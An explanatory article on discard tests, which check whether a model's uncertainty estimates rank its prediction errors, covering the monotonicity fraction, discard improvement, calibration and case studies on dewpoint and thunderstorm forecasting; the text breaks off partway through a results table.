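# Discard tests: checking whether a model's uncertainty ranks its errors

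## How a discard test is run

A discard test checks whether a predictive model's uncertainty estimates are informative about its errors. Many models, including many neural networks, give an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. The analyst takes a set of inputs with known outcomes, removes those with the highest uncertainty, and recomputes the average error on the rest, then repeats the process, removing more inputs each time. The error falls as uncertain inputs are removed if the estimates are informative, and stays roughly the same if they are not.

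Discard tests matter because people can handle the predictions they distrust in another way. Westermann and Evins (2020), in *Using Bayesian deep learning approaches for uncertainty-aware building energy surrogate models*, trained fast machine-learning models to imitate a slow simulation of a building's energy use. They proposed running the real simulation only for the designs on which the fast model was unsure. One simulation took about two minutes and ten seconds, so simulating all 3,000 test buildings would take about 108 hours, and simulating the most uncertain tenth would take about 11. Simulating only that tenth is worthwhile only if it contains a large share of the bad errors. It contained a fair number of them in this study, where removing it lowered the 90th percentile of the percentage error for heating from a gas furnace from 24.9% to 18.9%.

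### Predictions, losses and uncertainty scores

Each input in the test has a prediction, a true outcome and a loss, which measures how bad the prediction was. For a temperature forecast, the loss might be the squared difference between forecast and observation. For a classifier, which picks one of several categories, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A finer-grained loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

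The analyst sorts the predictions by an uncertainty score, which, unlike the loss, must be available before anyone knows the outcome. The scores that take the least computation come straight from a classifier's output probabilities. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), which compares such scores on small colour photographs, gives the two standard ones. The first is one minus the probability of the top class. The second is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. The two scores can order inputs differently. For example, probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3, 0) both give a top-class score of 0.3, but their entropies are 0.80 and 0.61. With only two classes, the scores always produce the same order and therefore the same discard test.

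Other scores need several predictions for the same input. An ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point, and the score is the spread of their answers. Dropout gives a cheaper imitation. It is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network, and if the user leaves it on at prediction time, repeated runs of a single network give slightly different answers. Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting*, used ensembles of 10 networks and, separately, 50 dropout runs. In both cases the score is the variance

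σ² = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²,

where pᵢ is the probability from run i and p̄ is the average over the N runs. In regression, where the target is a quantity and there are no class probabilities to use, a network can have a second output trained to predict the standard deviation of its own error.

Suppose five networks all assign a probability of 0.5 to a fire. Their variance is zero, although the entropy is at its maximum. If their answers are instead 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.04. These cases illustrate a distinction made throughout the literature. Epistemic uncertainty, such as the networks' disagreement over the fire, comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more examples of the same kind do not remove it. *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (Lambert,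 Forbes and colleagues, 2022), a review of 130 papers on medical images, classifies scores computed from a single network's output probabilities as purely aleatoric because they don't account for uncertainty about the network's weights.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their definitions imply. Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues (2023), in *Creating and Evaluating Uncertainty Estimates with Neural Networks for Environmental-Science Applications*, note that mathematicians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from a random process, whereas machine-learning researchers use the word for any uncertainty that originates in the given dataset, random or not. Under the machine-learning usage, adding new measurements to each example can lower the aleatoric part, which is supposedly irreducible, and raise the epistemic part.

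A discard test can use any score that ranks the inputs, even one from a model other than the one making the predictions. For example, Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, trained an uncertainty module on one collection of satellite and aerial images, applied it unchanged to other collections, and used its scores to discard inputs when testing separate classifiers.

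### The procedure

With a loss and an uncertainty score for every test input, the analyst proceeds as follows.

1. Sort the inputs from the most uncertain to the least.
2. Split the sorted list into batches of equal size.
3. Remove the most uncertain batch that remains.
4. Recompute the error on the inputs still in the test.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the batches run out.

The model stays fixed throughout the test, so its predictions for the remaining inputs do not change. Only the set of inputs the analyst averages over gets smaller. The discard fraction is the share of inputs removed so far. The remaining inputs form the retained set, and their share of the original total is the coverage, which equals one minus the discard fraction. The average loss on the retained set is called the selective risk. The discard curve plots the error on the retained set against the discard fraction.

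Removing the last batch leaves no questions to average over. Gogulapati treats the risk of an empty set as undefined and warns against replacing it with zero, because that would reward a model for answering no questions. The curve therefore ends before the last batch is removed.

For example, ten inputs sorted from most to least uncertain might have losses of 2.0, 1.2, 1.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The total is 7.3, so the mean loss is 0.73. Removing the two most uncertain inputs lowers the total by 3.2 to 4.1, so the mean over the remaining eight is 0.51. The third column below shows the mean loss as we continue removing inputs two at a time. The two columns to its right are reference lines.

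| Discard fraction | Inputs retained | Mean loss, sorted by uncertainty | Mean loss expected from random discarding | Mean loss under the oracle ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

The error falls three times and then rises at the last step. Discarding a batch lowers the error exactly when the batch has a higher mean loss than the inputs that remain, because the mean before the step is a weighted average of those two means. At the last step, the discarded pair has losses of 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.15. The remaining pair, the two predictions the model was surest of, averages 0.25 because one of them has a loss of 0.4. With so few inputs left, a single confident mistake of moderate size is enough to raise the error.

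Random discarding is the baseline for an uninformative score. Every input is equally likely to be kept, so the expected mean loss of the retained inputs equals that of the full set at every discard fraction, which gives a flat line at 0.73. A single random run will vary around that line, and it varies more as the retained set shrinks. There are 210 ways to keep four of these ten inputs, and only two of them give a mean loss of 0.20 or lower, so an uninformative score would be very unlikely to produce the result at a discard fraction of 0.6. There are 45 ways to keep two inputs, and eight of them give a mean loss of 0.25 or lower, so the last point of the curve is weak evidence even though it lies far below the flat line.

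The oracle ranking, at the other extreme, discards the inputs with the largest actual losses first. No model can achieve it in practice, since it requires knowing the outcomes, but it gives the lowest possible curve for this set of losses. Westermann and Evins plotted their models' curves against it and took a large gap between the two as a sign that the uncertainty estimates did little to help predict errors. In the example, the gap closes at a discard fraction of 0.4, because both rankings have by then removed the same four inputs, with losses of 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.9.

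A user can also use the curve to choose an uncertainty cutoff. Suppose an application can tolerate a mean loss of at most 0.3, and the curve first drops below that level at a discard fraction of 0.4. The user can look up the uncertainty score at that fraction and rely on the model only when the score is lower. Haynes and colleagues recommend this for operational forecasting where an alternative method exists, because the uncertainty score is available in real time and the actual error is not. This approach assumes that new inputs resemble the tested ones.

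### Held-out data and tied scores

A discard test must use inputs the model did not learn from. A network has already fitted the answers in its training data, so its losses there are too small, and they may be smallest on strange inputs that it has memorised. A curve from such data reflects this fitting and gives little idea of how well the scores will rank errors on new inputs. Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems*, trained their networks on 8,000 synthetic climate maps, used another 5,000 to decide when to stop training, and computed their results on a further 5,000.

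The same precaution applies to every choice that somebody makes by looking at labels. If an analyst tries several scores on the test set and keeps the one with the steepest curve, that curve flatters the winner. A threshold read off the test set has the same problem. Gogulapati is unusually strict here and divides 60,000 images into six separate groups:

- 45,000 to train the classifier,
- 2,000 to choose which stage of training to keep,
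- 1,000 to compute a typical feature vector for each class, which one of the scores requires,
- 1,000 to fit the scores that combine several signals and to lay out candidate thresholds,
- 1,000 to choose among those thresholds,
- 10,000 for the final evaluation.

Few applications have this many labels to spare. An analyst who chooses one fixed score in advance needs only a training set, perhaps a validation set, and a test set.

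Ties matter less, but they can change the results, and they are common when the score takes few distinct values, such as the number of ensemble members that disagree with the majority. Suppose that in the example the fourth and fifth inputs, with losses of 0.9 and 0.3, had the same uncertainty score. The cut at a discard fraction of 0.4 would pass between them, and only the order of rows in the file would determine which one is kept. The mean loss on the six retained inputs would be 0.27 if the software kept the input with the loss of 0.3, and 0.37 if it kept the other.

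Gogulapati avoids dependence on the order of tied inputs by reporting the expected mean loss when ties are ordered at random. Here the retained set has five inputs whose losses add up to 1.3, plus one input from the tied pair, whose average loss is 0.6. The expected mean is 1.9 divided by six, or 0.32. An alternative is to keep every input whose score is at or below some threshold. This keeps or discards tied inputs together, but the discard fractions are no longer exact tenths.

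### Two summary scores

Haynes and colleagues attach two numbers to the curve. Let N be the number of discard fractions at which the analyst computed the error, starting here with zero, and let εᵢ be the error at the i-th of them. The monotonicity fraction (MF) is the share of steps at which the error does not rise:

MF = (1/(N − 1)) Σ I(εᵢ ≥ εᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1, …, N − 1.

The symbol I stands for 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The discard improvement (DI) is the average fall in error per step:

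DI = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (εᵢ − εᵢ₊₁), summed over the same steps.

The worked example has five discard fractions and so four steps. The error does not rise at three of them, so MF is 3/4. The falls in error are 0.22, 0.25, 0.07 and −0.05 after rounding, and their average, DI, is 0.12. The intermediate errors cancel in the sum for DI, so DI equals the first error minus the last, divided by the number of steps. In this example, that is (0.73 − 0.25)/4. For the oracle ranking, MF is 1 and DI is 0.16. Random discarding has an expected DI of zero.

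MF ranges from 0 to 1 and has no units. DI has the same units as the error, so a value in degrees cannot be compared with a value in cross-entropy. Both scores also depend on batch size. Removing the ten inputs one at a time, in the same order, gives an MF of 8/9 and a DI of 0.07, although the model and the ranking are unchanged. Comparisons therefore make sense only between models tested on the same inputs, with the same loss and discard fractions. Haynes and colleagues advise reading the two scores together because either can mislead on its own.

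The choice of loss matters just as much. Suppose the ten losses are cross-entropies from a classifier with two classes, and the uncertainty score is the spread across an ensemble. A prediction is wrong when the true class received a probability below one half, which means a loss above 0.69. The four largest losses are therefore wrong answers, and the other six are right. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the curve runs 0.40, 0.25, 0, 0, 0. It never rises, so MF becomes 1. The upturn at the end of the cross-entropy curve disappears because it came from a correct answer that the model gave with a rather low probability, which does not count as an error.

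Using one minus the top-class probability as the score and cross-entropy as the loss calls for some caution. When a prediction is correct, both are computed from the same probability p, with a score of 1 − p and a loss of −ln p, so the score ranks correct predictions perfectly by loss. Part of the fall in the curve would therefore appear for any classifier, and the informative part is where the wrong predictions are in the ranking. Counting errors instead of using cross-entropy, or taking the score from an ensemble's spread, avoids this built-in agreement.

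### Ranking and calibration

A discard test uses the uncertainty scores only to order the inputs. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged, so the curve, the MF and the DI also stay the same. The same is true of squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms. The test therefore cannot detect a model that understates its uncertainty by the same factor everywhere. For example, suppose a model states uncertainties of 1, 2 and 3 degrees for three temperature forecasts, but the typical errors in such cases are 2, 4 and 6 degrees. The ranking is correct, but the error bars are half as wide as they should be.

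Calibration, the agreement between the stated size of an uncertainty and what is observed, needs a different test. The spread–skill plot is a common one for forecasts with a stated standard deviation. The analyst groups predictions with similar stated standard deviations, computes the root-mean-square error in each group, and checks whether it matches the stated standard deviation. For class probabilities, the analyst checks, for example, whether about 80% of all predictions made with a probability of 0.8 are correct.

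*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) gives an example of good ranking with poor calibration. It compares three ways of attaching uncertainty to air pressure on car bodies, as predicted by neural networks that stand in for computer-aided engineering simulations. The raw scale of one uncertainty estimate was unsuitable for error bars without recalibration, but its ordering could still help engineers find the regions with high error and decide which locations to review first. Recalibrating with an increasing function doesn't change the order, so an analyst can often repair the scale afterwards but can't fix a bad ranking this way.

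A model can also be well calibrated but useless at ranking its errors. If it attaches the same uncertainty to every prediction, that uncertainty can match the overall size of its errors but give no reason to discard one input before another. Westermann and Evins raise this problem with their own calibration plot, so they also measured how much the uncertainty estimates varied between inputs.

Haynes and colleagues write that a spread–skill plot can be ideal even if the model cannot accurately rank the uncertainty of its own predictions. That is true when the stated uncertainties are all alike or when the misordering is within groups, but not when it is across groups. If the error matches the stated uncertainty in every group, then groups with higher stated uncertainty have higher error, and removing them lowers the average. A model that is calibrated at every level will therefore have a falling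 curve, though the fall may be slight. A falling curve doesn't show whether the model is calibrated.

### One curve under several names

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than today's neural networks. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) mentions research from 1970. Chow's rule, as it is now called, follows from a short calculation. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal a penalty of λ, a number between 0 and 1. If the most probable class has probability p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so refusing has the lower penalty whenever 1 − p exceeds λ. The rule therefore sets a threshold on the top-class uncertainty score. Lowering λ from 1 towards 0 moves the threshold through the whole ranking,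 and researchers plot the resulting trade-off between errors and refusals as the error–reject curve.

Chow's rule is optimal when p is the true probability. A trained model only estimates p, so whether that estimate sorts the errors properly has to be tested. Researchers who study rejection also distinguish two reasons to reject an input. One is ambiguity, where the input lies where the classes overlap, and the other is novelty, where the model had little or no training data near the input. These correspond closely to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

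Later papers used different vocabulary and axes. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, plotted accuracy against the share of samples rejected. They were concerned with gene-expression data and health care, where comparisons of classifiers usually forced every method to classify every sample. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" and described rejection as a trade-off between risk and coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines selective risk as the expected cost of a misclassification among accepted predictions, and coverage as the probability that the classifier accepts a prediction. One version of the problem is to find the rule with the most coverage that keeps the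 risk at or below a target. Risk and coverage are defined over the whole population of possible inputs, and the averages in a discard test estimate them from a finite sample.

Environmental scientists came to the curve through what meteorologists call forecasts of opportunity, states of the atmosphere or ocean that make the future easier to predict than usual. Barnes and Barnes trained a network to output a predicted value and a standard deviation σ, then kept only the predictions with the smallest σ. The error shrank as coverage went down. They used this thresholding as the baseline for a method in which the network learns to abstain during training. The abstention method gives each training example a weight equal to the smaller of 1 and (κ/σ)², where κ is a scale taken from the data, so an example with σ twice as large as κ counts for a quarter. A penalty on low weights stops the network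 from assigning a large σ to every example. On their synthetic climate data the abstaining networks beat the baseline, though they described the baseline as very powerful. The companion paper, *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems* (2021), adds "abstain" as an eleventh output to a ten-class network.

Haynes and colleagues credit Barnes and Barnes as the inspiration for their discard test and note that it resembles a filtering experiment in a 2020 textbook by Dürr and colleagues. Haynes's group added the test's current name and the two scores, MF and DI. Westermann and Evins had already used the word "discard" three years earlier, calling their version "discard-ranking".

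All these plots contain the same information. Coverage is one minus the discard fraction, so switching between them reverses the horizontal axis. When the loss counts errors, accuracy is one minus the selective risk, so switching between those flips the vertical axis. If we treat the worked example as a two-class classifier and remove four of its ten inputs, it appears on each plot as follows.

| Name of the plot | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Position of the example |
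|---|---|---|---|
| Discard curve | Discard fraction | Mean loss, or another error measure | 0.4 across, 0.27 up |
| Risk–coverage curve | Coverage | Selective risk | 0.6 across, 0.27 up |
| Accuracy–rejection curve | Rejection rate | Accuracy | 0.4 across, 1.00 up |
| Error–reject curve | Rejection rate | Error rate among accepted inputs | 0.4 across, 0 up |

Usage is loose, and one study may plot error on one rejection curve and accuracy on another. *A Bayesian Hybrid Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Method for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the rejection curve from Nadeem and colleagues for language models adapted to specialised tasks. On a set of drug reviews, the model predicts customer satisfaction as a number, and the vertical axis is the mean squared error. Removing the most uncertain tenth of predictions lowered that error by 18.45%. When the task is sorting news articles into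 categories, the vertical axis is accuracy, and removing the same fraction raised accuracy by about 3%. If the uncertainty score is informative, the drug-review curve falls from left to right and the news curve rises. The curve on a risk–coverage plot also rises, because more of the uncertain inputs are retained towards the right.

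## Dewpoint forecasts and the limits of the two summary scores

In 2023 Haynes and colleagues first demonstrated the discard test on two regression tasks and a thunderstorm forecast. In each regression task, four neural networks made almost equally good predictions, but the dropout network's uncertainty estimates were much worse than the other three's. Its MF was poor in the first task and perfect in the second. This difference helps show what MF and DI measure.

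### Two tasks and four networks

The first task uses synthetic data with one input and one target. The target scatters narrowly around its average for some inputs and widely for others, so a good uncertainty estimate has to vary with the input. Haynes and colleagues trained three of the networks to describe this scatter. One outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Another outputs the four parameters of a sinh–arcsinh distribution, which can be skewed or have heavy tails. The third outputs a set of predictions at once, and its training loss, the continuous ranked probability score, is low when the distribution of the set matches the observations. The dropout network was not trained to describe the scatter. Its training loss was the mean squared error, and its uncertainty estimate was the standard deviation across its runs.

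The second task is to estimate dewpoint, the temperature to which air must cool before its moisture condenses, at 256 heights in the atmosphere. Forecasters use these profiles to anticipate thunderstorms. The networks start from a weather model's first guess and correct it with satellite data. Weather balloons launched over the central United States between January 2017 and August 2020 supplied the true values. The set of predictions and the group of dropout runs each had 60 members.

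In the table, "spread/error" is the average stated standard deviation divided by the root-mean-square error (RMSE). Its ideal value is 1, and lower values mean overconfidence.

| Network | Synthetic: spread/error | Synthetic: MF | Synthetic: DI | Dewpoint: RMSE (°C) | Dewpoint: spread/error | Dewpoint: MF | Dewpoint: DI (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.185 | 4.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
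| Sinh–arcsinh distribution | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.187 | 5.16 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Set of predictions | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.176 | 4.89 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Dropout | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.019 | 4.92 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Prediction quality cannot explain these differences. On the synthetic data, all four networks had a mean squared error about 84% to 85% lower than a forecast that always gives the average. On dewpoint, dropout had the second-lowest error of the four.

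### Why dropout missed the noise

A network trained on squared error learns the average outcome for each input. Suppose that dewpoints in some atmospheric state average −10 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is then −10. Dropout runs might return −10.4, −9.7 and −10.1, because each run estimates that same average and training does not push them to vary as widely as the outcomes do. The spread therefore reflects uncertainty about the average and leaves out the scatter of individual outcomes, which is usually what makes the error large. The dewpoint figures fit this account, since a ratio of 0.17 and an error of 4.92 degrees imply an average spread of about 0.8 degrees.

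*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), the original proposal for using dropout this way, included a noise term. It gave the variance of a prediction as the variance across runs plus a constant, the inverse of what they call the model precision. This constant can widen error bars that are too narrow, but it adds the same amount to every input's variance, so the order of the inputs stays the same and the discard curve does not change.

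To change the order, the noise term has to vary with the input. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, gave the dropout network a second output, σ², and trained it with the loss

(y − ŷ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²,

where y is the true value and ŷ the prediction. If the squared errors for some kind of input average 25, this loss is lowest on average at σ² = 25. The network can thus learn a standard deviation of 5 for those inputs although nobody labels the training data with uncertainties. The total variance is then the variance of ŷ across runs plus the average σ². Haynes and colleagues likewise concluded that dropout needs a loss of this probabilistic kind.

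The loss fits σ² to the errors by itself, so adding the spread across runs most likely leaves the total miscalibrated, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) warns. *CLEAR* (2025) objects that the sum weights the two parts equally, even where one is too small throughout. The weights matter for a discard test because changing them can reorder the inputs. For example, if one input has a model part of 1 and a noise part of 4, and another has parts of 3 and 1, the totals are 5 and 4, so the first input is discarded first. Doubling the model part changes the totals to 6 and 7, so the second input is discarded first.

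Dropout without a noise term is a reasonable choice when the data have no noise. The building simulation that Westermann and Evins imitated is essentially deterministic, so they left the noise term out.

Even there, dropout has to represent the model's own uncertainty well, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Haynes and colleagues wrote that dropout handles inputs outside the range of the training data well. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found otherwise on simple curves. They left a gap in the middle of the training data and compared dropout with two Bayesian methods, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network. Inside the gap, the uncertainty of both Bayesian methods grew, while dropout's stayed nearly constant. In a two-dimensional version, dropout's errors were large in the unsampled region but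 its spread was the same as elsewhere, so a discard test would have been unlikely to remove those bad predictions early. These were small networks on toy problems, and Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starting points gave an uncertainty profile more like the Bayesian ones, but this requires training several networks.

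### Size and order

The spread–skill plot clearly shows that dropout is overconfident on dewpoint. Its points lie above the line where error equals spread by a weighted average of 4.09 degrees, compared with 0.22 to 0.33 for the other networks. MF and DI don't measure this overconfidence. Multiplying every dropout spread by six would bring the overall ratio close to 1 without changing either score. Dropout's low DI of 0.09 therefore comes from a weaker ordering, not from its narrow error bars.

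The ratio of 0.17 comes from this one method and is weak evidence about neural weather forecasts in general. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports ratios between 0.91 and 1.10 for six weather variables one day ahead, although its ensemble is too narrow at the start of the forecast.

A good overall ratio can also hide a useless or even backward ranking. Suppose half the inputs have a stated standard deviation of 3 and a typical error of 1, and the other half have a stated standard deviation of 1 and a typical error of 3. The overall RMSE is √5, or 2.24, and the average stated standard deviation is 2. The ratio is 0.89, slightly better than the set of predictions' 0.88 on dewpoint. But discarding the half with the higher stated standard deviation raises the RMSE from 2.24 to 3.

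The full spread–skill plot would show this reversal because it plots the two halves separately. *Xaurora* (2026), which describes an AI weather model, uses a binned plot for this reason and notes that an overall ratio of 1 does not guarantee that spread tracks error locally. Rescaling all the spreads shifts the binned curve sideways, but only spread that varies with the weather situation can bring it onto the line.

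Binning can also hide problems that a discard curve reveals. Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, examined predictions for perovskites, a family of crystalline materials. ("Confidence curve" is a chemists' name for the discard curve.) In a calibration plot with 20 bins, the smaller uncertainties looked well calibrated. But the discard curve dropped sharply to zero before its end, because a cluster of predictions had stated uncertainties around 0.01 and errors no larger than 0.00000001. A calibration plot with 30 bins also revealed the cluster, but the analyst would have needed to know to use 30.

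People still confuse the two properties. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) applies the discard test to forecasts of new storms 10 to 60 minutes ahead and takes the falling curves as a sign that the uncertainty is "well-calibrated". The curves support only its other conclusion, that the uncertainty separates forecasts with large errors from those with small ones.

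### What a perfect MF means

Suppose n inputs remain in the test with a mean loss of R, and the analyst removes a batch of d inputs with a mean loss of B. The total loss was nR and is now nR − dB, spread over n − d inputs. Subtracting the old mean from the new one gives

(nR − dB)/(n − d) − R = −d(B − R)/(n − d) = d(R − B)/(n − d).

The error therefore falls whenever the batch was worse than the average of what was left (B > R). MF does not measure whether the batch was the worst one available.

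Suppose four equal batches have mean losses of 5, 9, 2 and 1, in order of removal. The mean loss of the remaining inputs starts at 4.25 and falls to 4, 1.5 and 1. The first two batches are in the wrong order, and swapping them changes the sequence to 4.25, 2.67, 1.5 and 1. MF is 1 and DI is 1.08 for both orders. The difference between 4 and 2.67 would matter a great deal to a user who could discard only a quarter of the inputs, but neither score reflects it.

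Still, a perfect MF is unlikely to occur by chance. Only two of the 24 possible orders of these four batches achieve it. If the score is uninformative and the batches are large, each step is close to an independent coin flip, because whether a batch is worse than the average of the later ones tells us almost nothing about how those later batches differ from each other. Over ten steps, an uninformative score would therefore get an MF of 1 about once in 1,000 tests. MF is good evidence that a ranking contains some information, but it is a poor measure of how much.

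On dewpoint, the dropout network's MF of 1 suggests that its spread contained information about the errors, but its DI of 0.09 shows that removing the uncertain cases reduced the error much less than it did for the other networks. Height is one plausible source of that information. The normal-distribution network was least uncertain near the ground and most uncertain in the middle and upper troposphere, and even a crude score that separated low levels from high ones would produce a falling discard curve.

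On the synthetic data, an MF of 0.30 means that the error fell or stayed the same at only three steps in ten. Haynes and colleagues correctly describe this as the opposite of the desired effect. But if the test had ten steps, an uninformative score would get an MF of 0.30 or lower about one time in six. We can't tell from MF alone whether dropout ranked the inputs backwards or hardly ranked them at all.

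Haynes and colleagues plotted the RMSE rather than the mean squared error on the vertical axis. Taking the square root preserves whether the error rises or falls at each step, so MF is the same for both measures, but DI differs.

### DI uses only the two ends

DI averages the falls in error over all the steps. The intermediate errors cancel in this average, so only the first and last errors on the curve affect DI.

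Two invented curves show the consequence. The first falls steadily (1.00, 0.96, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80), while the second rises four times and then drops (1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15, 1.20, 0.80). Both have a DI of 0.04, but the first has an MF of 1 and the second has an MF of 0.2.

Dropout's curve on the synthetic data resembled the second one. Its error usually rose as the discard fraction increased, then fell sharply between 0.8 and 0.9, and its DI was positive, at 0.019. Haynes and colleagues explain this by the sensitivity of a mean to outliers. Because the intermediate errors cancel, a more exact explanation is that the error at the last discard fraction was below the error at the first. If the same drop had come in the middle of the curve and the error had then climbed back to its starting value, DI would have been zero.

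Large changes in the mean loss are also easier near the end. In the formula for removing a batch, the gap between R and B is multiplied by d/(n − d). This factor is 1/9 for the first tenth of the inputs, but 1 when the discard fraction goes from 0.8 to 0.9, because that step removes half of the remaining inputs. The same gap therefore changes the mean loss nine times as much in the later step, where sampling error is also largest.

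When several models start from nearly the same error, differences in their DI come almost entirely from the few predictions each model was surest of. For dewpoint, the starting errors ranged from 4.89 to 5.16 degrees. With ten steps, a DI of 0.35 would mean that the normal-distribution network finished with an RMSE of about 1.5 degrees, while a DI of 0.09 would put dropout at about 4.0. That difference matters to anyone who needs a small number of reliable forecasts. For someone who plans to discard only the most uncertain 20%, the curve's value at 0.2 is more useful than DI.

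### How far a perfect estimate can lower the curve

The oracle ranking sorts inputs by the losses that actually occurred. An uncertainty estimate can at best sort them by expected loss, the average loss over each input's possible outcomes. Some noisy inputs will have tiny errors by luck, and no estimate made beforehand can identify them.

Suppose a model predicts both the average outcome and the noise level exactly. Half the inputs have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have a standard deviation of 3. The expected squared errors are 1 and 9, so the expected mean squared error over all inputs is 5. Discarding the noisier half lowers it to 1. The remaining inputs are all equally uncertain, so the expected curve is flat from there on.

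The oracle does much better, with a mean squared error of about 0.35 at a discard fraction of 0.5. It keeps the 28% of noisy inputs that happened to have small errors and discards the 28% of quiet inputs that happened to have larger ones. The gap between 1 and 0.35 comes from chance, and the model cannot close it because its uncertainty estimates already reflect everything that can be known about the noise.

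This model loses credit even on MF. If the analyst removes the inputs a tenth at a time and stops at 0.9, the error falls at the first five steps. At the other four, the true curve is flat and the measured error rises or falls only through sampling noise, so the expected MF is about 7/9, or 0.78. Haynes and colleagues write that a model which ranks uncertainty correctly has an MF of 1. That is true of expected errors if they keep falling, but a finite test set can give a lower value.

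Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, measured the same limit with rank correlation, which is 1 when uncertainties and absolute errors are in identical order. They drew random errors from normal distributions whose standard deviations they knew exactly, and the correlation was only about 0.55. It fell to 0.31 when they restricted the standard deviations to a threefold range, which they consider more realistic for chemical data. They then tested random forests (models that average many decision trees) on a computed property of molecules. The forest trained on 150,000 molecules had a correlation of 0.14. Simulated errors drawn from that forest's own stated uncertainties gave only 0.21, which is a fairer comparison for 0.14 than 1 is.

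Classifiers have the same problem. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) bounds the gap between a classifier's curve and the oracle's by a sum of terms, including one for irreducible noise and another for ranking error. If a classifier is 90% accurate, the oracle reaches 100% accuracy by discarding the tenth of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. But if every input has a 10% chance of carrying an unpredictable label, all inputs are equally risky, and no score can be expected to lift accuracy above 90%. The whole gap is then due to noise, and the ranking error is zero. Cleaner or repeated labels can reduce the noise, while a score that reorders the inputs can reduce the ranking error.

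When the uncertainties are standard deviations, Pernot recommends replacing the oracle with a curve that shows what correct uncertainties would produce. The analyst draws an artificial error for each input from a distribution with mean zero and the stated standard deviation, then computes a discard curve from these errors. Repeating this several hundred times gives an average curve and a band around it. If the stated uncertainties are right, the real curve should lie within the band. Pernot prefers the RMSE to the mean absolute error because the average curve then depends only on the standard deviations, and not also on the assumed shape of the distribution.

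The real curve uses only the order of the uncertainties, but this reference also depends on their size, because its artificial errors scale with the stated values. Pernot tried it on a random forest for 2,040 diffusion measurements. The forest's uncertainties were too large by a factor of about √2. The real curve lay below the reference, and the total distance between them was 9.5, far above the limit of 1.1 for chance differences. Dividing every uncertainty by √2 left the real curve unchanged and moved the reference onto it. The distance fell to 0.77, below the new limit of 0.83. For the dropout network on dewpoint, the reference would start at roughly 1 degree and the real curve at 4.92, a mismatch that neither MF nor DI can detect.

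## Thunderstorm forecasts where the event is rare

Haynes and colleagues also ran the discard test on a classification task, forecasting thunderstorms over Taiwan one hour ahead. Storms cover only about 0.75% of the pixels. The discard curves fall at almost every step, but the most uncertain pixels contain most of the storms, and removing them makes the remaining pixels much easier to forecast. The error can therefore fall even if the uncertainty estimates are poor at separating good storm forecasts from bad ones.

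### Two networks over Taiwan

The networks take images from the Himawari-8 satellite at seven wavelengths, from the time of the forecast and from 20 and 40 minutes earlier. For each pixel, about 1.25 km across, they estimate the probability that radar will show a thunderstorm an hour later. Haynes and colleagues used a training loss that gives more credit for correct storm forecasts, because one that rewarded correct "storm" and "no storm" forecasts equally would produce a network that almost never forecasts a storm.

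They compared uncertainty from dropout, with 100 runs per forecast, with uncertainty from quantile regression, in which a single network outputs 17 quantiles of a distribution over the storm probability, such as its median. The uncertainty score is the standard deviation in both cases. They trained 125 dropout networks and 90 quantile networks with different settings, and picked one of each kind by weighing several scores on validation data. The table gives the results on separate test data.

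| Measure | Dropout | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| MF | 94.74% (18 of 19 steps) | 100% |
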